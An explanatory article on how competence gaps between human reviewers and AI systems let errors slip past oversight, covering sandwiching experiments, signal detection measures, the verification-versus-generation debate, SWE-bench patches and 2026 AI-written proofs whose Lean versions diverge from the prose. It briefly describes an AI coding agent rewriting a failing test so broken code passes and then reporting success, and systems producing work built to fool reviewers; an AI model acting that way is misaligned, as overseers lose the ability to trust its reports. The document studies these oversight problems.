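# Competence asymmetry between human overseers and AI systems, and why it makes errors hard to detect

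## What it means for an AI system to be more competent than its reviewer

Competence asymmetry exists when an AI system is better than its human reviewer at the task under review. The reviewer decides whether to accept, correct or reject the system's output. For example, a radiologist might review a program's reading of a scan, or an engineer might review a few hundred lines of machine-written code. A reviewer who is less competent than the system often cannot tell a correct output from a wrong one. Because the system is right more often than they are, they also have a reason to side with it when in doubt, including in the cases where it is wrong.

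The difficulty is older than modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave its classic statement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of process plants and aircraft. Engineers install an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. To do this, the operator has to know how the process should behave at each moment, which takes special training or special displays. A computer that follows fully specified rules also works faster than a person, takes more variables into account and applies more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the engineers gave the decision to the computer because human judgement was not good enough,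 the operator has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting the result, which is why Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task".

Later writers have restated the point, sometimes with important changes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that the people whose imperfections an AI system is meant to compensate for end up overseeing it, and they give medical diagnosis as a typical case. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes the control system as doing the job "more reliably, or cheaper" than the operator. Adding "or cheaper" weakens the argument somewhat, because an operator replaced by a cheaper machine may still be the better judge, in which case monitoring the machine is not an impossible task.

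Part of Bainbridge's argument is about speed, and when speed is the only problem, more time can solve it. An engineer with the computer's log and a free week can work through the rules by hand until they find the step that went wrong. The extra time does not help someone who has no idea what a right decision would look like. Bainbridge suggested having the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. This gives up some of the advantage for which the engineers wanted the computer.

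### A gap relative to a task, and a test for it

Competence asymmetry is always specific to a reviewer and a task. A radiologist may be worse than a program at spotting a small bleed on a head scan but better at knowing whether the patient's history makes a bleed likely.

The test for whether it explains a missed error is this: would the reviewer still miss the error with full attention and ample time?

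Human results on GPQA, a set of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2024, give an idea of how large such a gap can be. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, about nine points better than guessing, although they spent over half an hour on average with unrestricted access to the web.

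"Ample time" has to mean as much time as a conscientious reviewer could use without becoming a specialist, since an outsider given ten years could become one. People can sometimes check an answer they could not have produced, so a reviewer who is worse at the task will not fail the test on every error. The asymmetry describes the two parties over a whole task, whereas the test is meant to explain why one particular error got through.

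Errors also get through for other reasons, the most familiar of which is inattention. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles and finds the job so dull that their mind wanders. If this person were rested and shown the ten seconds in which a car drifted out of its lane, they would see the error. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* uses "the control problem" to mean people's tendency to become complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident when they face a reliable machine. This tendency mostly belongs with inattention, because "unduly" implies that the person could have done better.

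Sometimes an AI system produces more work than its reviewer has time to read. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect automated researchers to generate more experiments, code and decisions per unit of time than human ones, and they list this separately from the worry that errors may be harder to notice. If an engineer arrives in the morning to a thousand small code changes, any one of which they could check properly in ten minutes, nine colleagues would help a good deal. They would help much less with an error that none of the ten knows enough to recognise.

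Opaque systems are a harder case, because an error inside one can go undetected however much time and attention a reviewer gives it. The test therefore needs a second question: would a more competent reviewer catch the error in the same material? In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that illustrates the problem on a small scale, using five language models as overseers instead of people. An AI assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as budget, food and service, and the overseer accepted or rejected the recommendation after seeing a set of review excerpts. In half of the trials, the excerpts had no label to show which restaurant they were about, and expertise in restaurants could not have supplied that information. The overseers often rejected correct recommendations in this condition, and in about 60% of those cases they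 said they could not tie the evidence to its restaurant. This complaint disappeared when the excerpts were labeled. A reviewer who lacks competence, by contrast, would not know how to interpret an excerpt even with its label.

Deliberate deception is different again, because the output is built to mislead. A coding agent might rewrite a failing test so that a broken program passes, and then report success. Chen and colleagues tested something similar by adding to some wrong recommendations a false statement that the assistant had re-examined the criterion in question and confirmed it. The overseers still caught practically every error, because the evidence against the recommendation was on the screen. A lie may therefore achieve very little when the reviewer can check it, and become dangerous when the reviewer is less competent than the system. That competence gap can also let errors through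 without any bad intent, since a system can be honestly mistaken, lay out all its reasoning, and still get the mistake past its reviewer.

Sterz and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs the power to change something, control over their own actions, the right intentions, and "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when. A reviewer can have a working stop button, a clear head and good intentions, and still not know when to press the button. These problems can also occur together, as when a tired reviewer checks difficult work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish related conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Competence asymmetry mainly interferes with interpretation.

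### How an experiment can know that the reviewer was wrong

An experimenter studying errors that reviewers cannot detect needs a way to identify those errors that is more reliable than the reviewer's judgement, and preferably more reliable than the experimenter's own. The experimenter therefore uses an answer key, a trusted set of correct answers, to score both the AI system and the reviewer.

The easiest way to get an answer key is to use questions that specialists have already settled. The key is then only as reliable as the specialists, and on GPQA, people with the right training disagreed with it about a third of the time. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, addresses this by including only questions that both experts who independently tried them got right and most non-experts got wrong. Agreement among the experts makes the key more trustworthy, and the non-experts' failure ensures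 that there is a gap in competence to study.

Another way is to plant the errors. Chen and colleagues wrote the wrong restaurant recommendations themselves, making each violate exactly one criterion. They also recorded whether an overseer who rejected a wrong recommendation named the criterion it violated, and in 98% of cases the overseer did. This check is useful because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error without understanding any. But planting errors biases the sample. The evidence that exposed the mistake was always visible, so any careful reviewer could have found it, and such an experiment tests care and suspicion more than competence. More generally, whoever plants an error understands it, so the sample leaves out the errors that nobody would have thought of.

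Experimenters can also create the gap themselves by withholding facts from the reviewer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer questions about short stories of some 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help, participants got 49% right, against a published estimate of 93.5% for people with no such limit. By the test above, this only stands in for a competence gap, since the gap closes when people have time to read. But it turns ordinary readers into reviewers who know less than the system, and experimenters know what those reviewers are missing.

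"Sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues developed, is the design closest to the real situation. It uses a task that an AI model already does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get the model to do the task reliably, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded, and the experts then score the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system that surpassed all human specialists, except that here the experts can tell them afterwards how wrong they were.

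The larger aim is scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues define as the ability to give AI models reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that will "remain effective" once models begin to reach broadly human-level performance. Training a language model to behave well usually relies on people who rate its answers, so it does not correct errors those people cannot see. A sandwiching experiment succeeds if it yields a method that the non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them.

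Their own trial of the idea was small and, as they say, relaxed. An existing answer key took the place of the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Besides the timed stories, the trial used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, where participants were limited by a lack of knowledge. Each task had four participants and 100 questions per condition. On MMLU, participants alone scored 57%, the model at its best scored 66%, and participants who could question the model scored 75%. Experts would score an estimated 90%. It is encouraging that the pair beat the model, but in other experiments such pairs have done worse than the AI alone.

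The figures on confidence are less encouraging. Access to the model raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. On 84 questions, their pooled vote reached 99%, the maximum confidence the scoring allowed, but 19% of those answers were wrong. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims from the model, and without the answer key they would not have known about the errors. These numbers call for caution because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant per task who, working alone, did far better than the others and better than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer gets. The model dates from 2022 and is very weak by current standards.

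Sandwiching also works only where some experts are still better than the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people struggle, by definition, to evaluate performance on the tasks that call for scalable oversight. When a system trained with such oversight appears to be misbehaving, the overseer may not know how to respond, because the system may have gone wrong or the overseer may have failed to understand it.

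### Four measures of a reviewer

Even with an answer key, counting how often the reviewer was right hides most of what one wants to know.

Take 100 outputs of an AI system, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 4 of the right ones. Reviewer B rejects 3 of the wrong ones and 1 of the right ones. A has judged 6 + 76 = 82 outputs correctly, and B has judged 3 + 79 = 82 correctly. On accuracy they are equals. But A lets 14 wrong outputs through and B lets 17 through, and if the outputs are drug doses this is the number that counts. (Somebody who accepts everything without looking scores 80.)

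The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. It is 30% (6 out of 20) for A and 15% (3 out of 20) for B. The false alarm rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. It is 5% (4 out of 80) for A and 1.25% (1 out of 80) for B. B catches half as many errors as A and raises a quarter as many false alarms. B may be worse at seeing errors, or only more reluctant to object.

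Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, gives a way to describe what it means for an AI system to be more competent than its reviewer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for oversight, on the ground that oversight is only effective if people reliably detect errors. In this framework, every output raises some doubt in the reviewer, who rejects it if the doubt exceeds a fixed amount, called the objection threshold. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average than right ones, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity is how far apart the right and wrong outputs lie on the scale of doubt, and it does not depend on the threshold.

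In the standard version of the theory the doubts about right and about wrong outputs each follow a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, and at zero the person cannot tell the two apart at all. The formula is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

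where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. For A this gives −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1. For B it gives −1.04 + 2.24, or about 1.2. The threshold has a measure of its own, c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values. Higher means that the reviewer needs more doubt before rejecting.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | Judged correctly | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
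|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 82 | 30% | 5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 82 | 15% | 1.25% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| C | 14 | 12 | 82 | 70% | 15% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

A and B detect errors about equally well, but their thresholds differ. B's slightly higher d′ is not meaningful, since one more false alarm would lower it to 0.9. Reviewer C shows that the same accuracy score of 82 can also hide a real difference in sensitivity. C catches 14 of the 20 errors and is much better than A or B at telling good work from bad.

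All of this requires an answer key, and for some kinds of error people disagree about what belongs in it. Langer and colleagues want to apply the framework to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but they point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

In practice, thresholds can shift while accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present, with c lower by 0.19 from a baseline of 1.16. A third group, which could explore the evidence with the system's help but got no recommendation, had about the same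 threshold as the people who worked alone. This effect is related to the one that matters for oversight, but the threshold was for finding a theme, not for rejecting an AI system's output, and each person did only 20 puzzles. The language models tested by Chen and colleagues did reject outputs, and their thresholds could shift a great deal. As the assistant described its own checking in more detail, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The five models together caught nearly all the errors throughout.

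Competence asymmetry produces low sensitivity, but inattention and opacity do too, so d′ alone cannot identify the cause. Telling reviewers to be stricter changes only their threshold, and when sensitivity is low, the number of right outputs they reject rises quickly. If Reviewer A, with a d′ of 1.1, had to catch 18 of the 20 wrong outputs, A would also reject about 45 of the 80 right ones, assuming the same bell curves.

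## Checking an answer one could not have produced

A reviewer who is much worse than an AI system at a task can still judge its answers well if checking an answer takes less skill than producing one. Much of the hope for human oversight of very capable systems rests on this premise, which is clearly true for some tasks.

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks you to recover them from the product. This is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that. If an AI system gave you two numbers as the factors, your laptop could multiply them and compare the result with the product in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses the example of Sudoku. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but a child who could never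 have solved it can check that a filled-in grid keeps the printed clues and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. It consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given Sudoku has a solution, for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. For Sudoku, the certificate is the filled-in grid. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows as some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, rather than as 2ⁿ. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

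The definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". There is no known general way to give a short proof that a very large Sudoku has no solution. But a reviewer often wants to know that something doesn't exist, such as a security hole in a program or a harmful side effect of a plan.

### Ways to check, and what each one needs

The best thing a weaker reviewer can have is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that settles whether an answer is right, because the reviewer then doesn't need to trust the source of the answer. Anyone can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a system that is trying to deceive. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof of a theorem step by step. But most of the work that people want from AI systems has no certificate. For example, no short piece of evidence settles whether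 a treatment plan is the best one for a patient.

Tests are the usual substitute. The tester picks a few cases where they know what should happen and checks whether it does. This takes less knowledge than doing the work, but the tester has to think of the cases that matter. A website like Instagram, another of Wei's examples, takes a team of engineers years to build, while other people can quickly verify that it works. They can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, because the screen would look the same either way. Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a coding task whose tests look for a function with one particular name, so many valid solutions fail.

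Redoing the work demands more competence than any other way of checking an answer, so it suits a weaker reviewer least. The outsiders who got 34% on GPQA would disagree with a good AI system on most questions, nearly always because of their own mistakes. The method works much better if a second party who is as good as the system can redo the work independently of it.

A reviewer who cannot judge a whole answer may be able to judge it one step at a time. This works only if they are competent to judge each step and the answer is right whenever every step is. Even then, long arguments are hard to check. Suppose one step in a 500-step argument is wrong, and the reviewer catches 90% of wrong steps but also objects to 1% of right ones. They will probably object to the wrong step, but also to about five right ones, and must then work out which objection is correct. Sometimes nobody can locate the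 flaw in an argument. Other mistakes, such as following a bad plan competently, do not belong to any single step.

Checking an answer by waiting for the outcome requires almost no knowledge, since anyone can see whether a bridge is still standing. But this works only if the outcome arrives while it is still useful, the reviewer can tolerate a bad one, and the outcome depends more on the decision than on luck. A doctor who follows a system's advice on one patient learns little from the patient's recovery if most such patients recover anyway.

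### Sacrifices and blunders

In chess, a sacrifice means giving up a piece for a later advantage. A weak player who sees a strong one give up a rook often cannot tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder, because the rook is lost in both cases.

A short sacrifice has something like a certificate. If it forces checkmate within three moves, the strong player can show an answer to every defence, and the weak player can check each one. This quickly becomes impossible as sacrifices get deeper. If the opponent has about 30 legal replies each time, a full account of their next three moves has 27,000 branches, and a full account of their next ten has about 590 trillion. Most of these replies are bad and a strong player ignores them, but the weak player lacks the skill to tell which ones are bad.

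Even the best Go players can struggle to judge a move they would not have found themselves. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, which professionals considered too high for that kind of move. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank commentating in English, called it very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move.

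The win is weaker evidence that move 37 was good than it may seem, because a game has some 200 moves and a player can win despite a bad one. In the fourth game, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo played a series of strange moves that were mistakes, and it lost. A reviewer who had learned from the second game to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have trusted these too.

### Code that passes its tests

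Software seems to suit the premise better, because a program either passes its tests or does not. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, an AI model writes a patch (a change to the project's code) and an automated grader runs tests on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents also relied on tests, assuming that code was correct if it passed its unit tests.

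METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures how far this can mislead. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, and most of the patches had passed the grader. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They reviewed as they normally would, except that they had no automated checks to run and did not require patches to include tests.

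The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the maintainers' scores and the grader's higher scores from 35 percentage points to about 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

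Some of the rejected patches were only verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or did not properly fix the problem they were meant to solve. METR compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the newer model passed far more often, but that more of its passing patches failed to do their main job.

METR does not claim to have found a limit to what AI models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, and later ones may do better. The maintainers' judgments are also imperfect, since they rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted. Still, they saw problems that the tests had missed. A person who cannot read code can rely only on the tests, and would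 have accepted every patch that passed.

Experts can write better checks for other people to use, but this takes a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark, launched in June 2026, designed to measure whether AI-written code is good enough to merge. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, worked with more than 20 maintainers and reports 40 hours of effort per task. A submission earns points on a list of weighted criteria but scores zero if it fails any of the essential ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. By Cognition's own measurement, the false positive rate is 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. A reviewer who uses such a list can be less competent than the system, but the people who write it need to know what makes code acceptable.

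### Research, and what the authors knew

Research is harder to test because a large part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. They did nearly all of the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments. But the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

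The paper that scored 1 was about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the data they were trained on, and the task was to design an alarm for this. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that looking inside had no advantage over methods that treat the model as a closed box. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question for months, called this conclusion "a huge leap". He knew from experience that these signals fail, but their failure does not show that other signals would fail too. He also recognised the agent's proposed alarm as either an earlier team's method or part of another team's, and asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public.

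The other paper examined whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. It found that the altered models did not begin misbehaving in the ways the agent had tested for. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, knew that such misbehaviour is hard to provoke, and attributed the null result largely to the small, hand-made training data. He also knew which control experiment was missing.

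A typical conference reviewer would have a few hours to review a paper and perhaps no experience with its specific question. NeurIPS does not ask its reviewers to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

Yet seeing that something was wrong did not take months of work on the question. The agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws the authors later named, such as the hand-picked traits and the thin basis for the negative conclusion. However, it listed them among lots of minor complaints, while the authors knew which were fatal. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the experiment gives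 no false alarm rate and cannot distinguish a good AI reviewer from one that rejects everything.

The authors may have been too harsh, since they knew that an AI agent had written the papers and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the researchers who ran the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they acknowledge. The researchers repeated the experiment on tables of data with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures.

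In this study, the reviewers were more competent than the agents, but a thorough review still required days of work from specialists on the exact question. If the agents had been more competent than the authors, there might have been nobody able to review their work.

### Is checking generally easier?

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, two AI alignment researchers, disagree about how widely the hopeful premise holds. Christiano thinks that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano's real intuition is the somewhat stronger one that checking solutions is generally easy.

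Checking work can be much easier than producing it and still be too hard for an overseer. If a specialist would need ten years to produce a piece of work, and checking it takes a hundredth of the effort, the check still takes the specialist about five weeks. A reviewer who is not a specialist may not be able to check it at all.

Wentworth's main objection, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, is that people get the intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one from problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. He gives a counterexample. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, for instance one that prints a word and stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

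In the comments on the post, two people, most likely Christiano and Wentworth, debate this. Christiano replies that reviewers do not have to judge every possible case. If he asks for a program that halts and receives one he cannot understand, he can reject it and ask for another. He also argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

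Wentworth answers that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem. He says that if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that if including an error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching cheating is enough for delegating work to AI. Wentworth is more worried about an adversary that looks for work that will fool the reviewer. Sending back doubtful cases does not help against such an adversary, because the reviewer will not doubt the work that fools them.

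Christiano also argues that AI systems can help with the checking. It is extremely hard to find out whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a hole that someone has pointed out. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, makes the same point about bugs that a second language model flags for a human reviewer. Christiano asks for examples of holes that remain hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out. He had looked at some entries from a contest in hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown them. Wentworth doubts that this is much evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice the examples that support his own side. Christiano replies that one can look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten hours or a lot of expertise to confirm, and that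 in software one can settle the question by carrying out the attack.

Another commenter points out that a reviewer can confirm one reported bug after another and still not know whether any are left. This seems to me the more serious difficulty for oversight.

 For this, the reviewer would have to trust the system that reports the bugs when it finds nothing more to report.

Christiano is right about tasks in which the system can back up its answer with evidence the reviewer can follow, such as the factors of a number or a specific bug. He is also right about ordinary delegated work, where catching a fair share of the errors is enough and the reviewer can reject whatever they do not understand. Wentworth is right about claims that a large piece of work contains no serious error, especially if a single miss would be a disaster or the system has learned to produce work that satisfies its reviewers.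 Rejecting whatever one does not understand also means rejecting more good work as the system improves. A reviewer with that policy would have rejected AlphaGo's mistakes in the fourth game, but also move 37, a strong move in the second game.

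## AI-written mathematical proofs in 2026 that experts could not follow

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI published mathematical proofs written by an unreleased AI model. Some were so long or so hard to read that specialists could not follow them. For the most prominent results, OpenAI also supplied a formal proof, which a computer can check. People still have to work out exactly what a formal proof establishes, and they disagreed about this for two of the three main releases.

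OpenAI had already paired written proofs with formal ones on a smaller scale that summer. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra. People wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then translated each one into Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Mathematicians call such a translation a formalisation.

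### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an answer to the question of whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. The question is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves in response to pressure, viscosity (internal friction) and outside forces. It had been open for about 90 years, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

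OpenAI says the equations of fluid motion can break down. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex spirals inwards, getting longer, thinner and faster until the equations break down, although the fluid's total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working as a group found the argument roughly 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

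*Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed out the announcement, with no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) reports that mathematicians spent the following weeks trying to follow the proof, which they thought was worth the effort because it came with Lean code. They took the theorem as established and read the proof to find out why it was true, whereas experts normally read a proof to find out whether the theorem is true.

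### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from the axioms, the rules of logic or something it has already checked. If any step fails, the code does not compile. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on the ten summer results, described this as a yes-or-no verdict that removes the need to trust the model. A reader should also confirm that nobody has added extra axioms or used the keyword "sorry", which lets code compile with a step missing.

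Formal verification helps most when a reviewer could not have followed the proof anyway. The proof assistant's kernel applies the same checks from the first page to the last, and its result does not depend on whether the proof is brilliant or clumsy.

But someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement, and all the definitions it depends on, to make sure that it means what its author thinks it means. For example, a slip in a definition could turn an intended theorem about prime numbers into the statement that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square. This statement has a valid proof, because there are no such primes and therefore no exceptions. A comparable slip for Navier–Stokes would be to leave out the requirement that the force on the fluid be smooth. The force could then be infinite, and it would be no surprise that the fluid reached infinite speed.

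Lean also cannot check whether a result is important or new. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's vice president of science claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions that the person who maintains the problem list did not know about.

When a paper and its Lean code appear side by side, it is easy to overlook whether the formal proof makes the same argument as the paper. If it doesn't, the computer has checked only the Lean argument, which nobody is reading, and not the one people read in the paper.

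### A correct formal proof of a wrong argument

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with school algebra how this can happen. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. They then wrote a wrong proof of it. According to this proof, p has the root −1 twice and the root 1 once, so

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

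and both factors are nonnegative for the values of x in question.

Neither claim holds. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the supposed factorisation gives −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation has the square on the other factor:

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative if x is at least −1, so the theorem follows.

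Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the incorrect proof and asked it to write the same argument in Lean code that compiles. The model worked out the right factorisation and returned a correct Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

The model had done what it needed to do to produce code that compiles. Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which an AI system starts from a formal statement and a prose proof, writes a formal proof guided by the prose, and revises it until Lean accepts it. If the prose proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof, and nothing in the loop checks whether the formal proof keeps the reasoning of the prose proof.

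A correct argument can get lost in the same way. Their second example is a theorem about a symmetric table of numbers, one that reads the same across its rows as down its columns. The theorem is that if you multiply the table by itself, the diagonal entries of the result add up to at least zero. The prose proof first rewrites the table in a simpler form. The model skipped this step in its Lean proof and used the fact that the sum is already a sum of squares. Its proof is arguably better, but the user had asked it to check the prose proof.

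### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in the Navier–Stokes proof. Their clearest example comes from a lemma, a smaller result that the main proof uses on the way. The lemma concerns functions on a flat square whose opposite edges join up. Given a smooth function F with an average of zero, one looks for the function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper states a bound on how large φ can be:

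size of φ and its first m derivatives ≤ C × size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives,

where C may depend on m but not on F. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives of F. It is a weaker result, since one has to know more about F to get the same information about φ.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. Solving for φ can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, where |k| is the size of the frequency, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by another factor of about (1 + |k|)ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, each wave in F has size at most about 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Multiplying the three together gives 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r²,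 which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets a series with a fourth power instead of a third, which is also finite.

By this calculation, the paper's figure of four looks right. The fifth derivative doesn't affect the main theorem either, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. The mismatch therefore seems harmless, with the paper stating something true that the Lean code does not prove. But readers can only see this by doing the calculation themselves, and many would have assumed that the computer had already done it.

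Their other example is harder to call harmless or harmful. It concerns a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be identical. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of how far apart the solutions are, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply their difference varies. Neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper's proof of its bound relies on a theorem cited from the literature, whereas the Lean proof takes a different route that needs only an easier version of that theorem, perhaps because Lean code cannot just cite a textbook.

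Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help find the mismatches. In one exchange they reproduce, the model located the extra derivative in less than three and a half minutes. They then had to confirm its findings by comparing the paper and the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They expect more mismatches, including in a companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, though they have not examined the companion proof closely.

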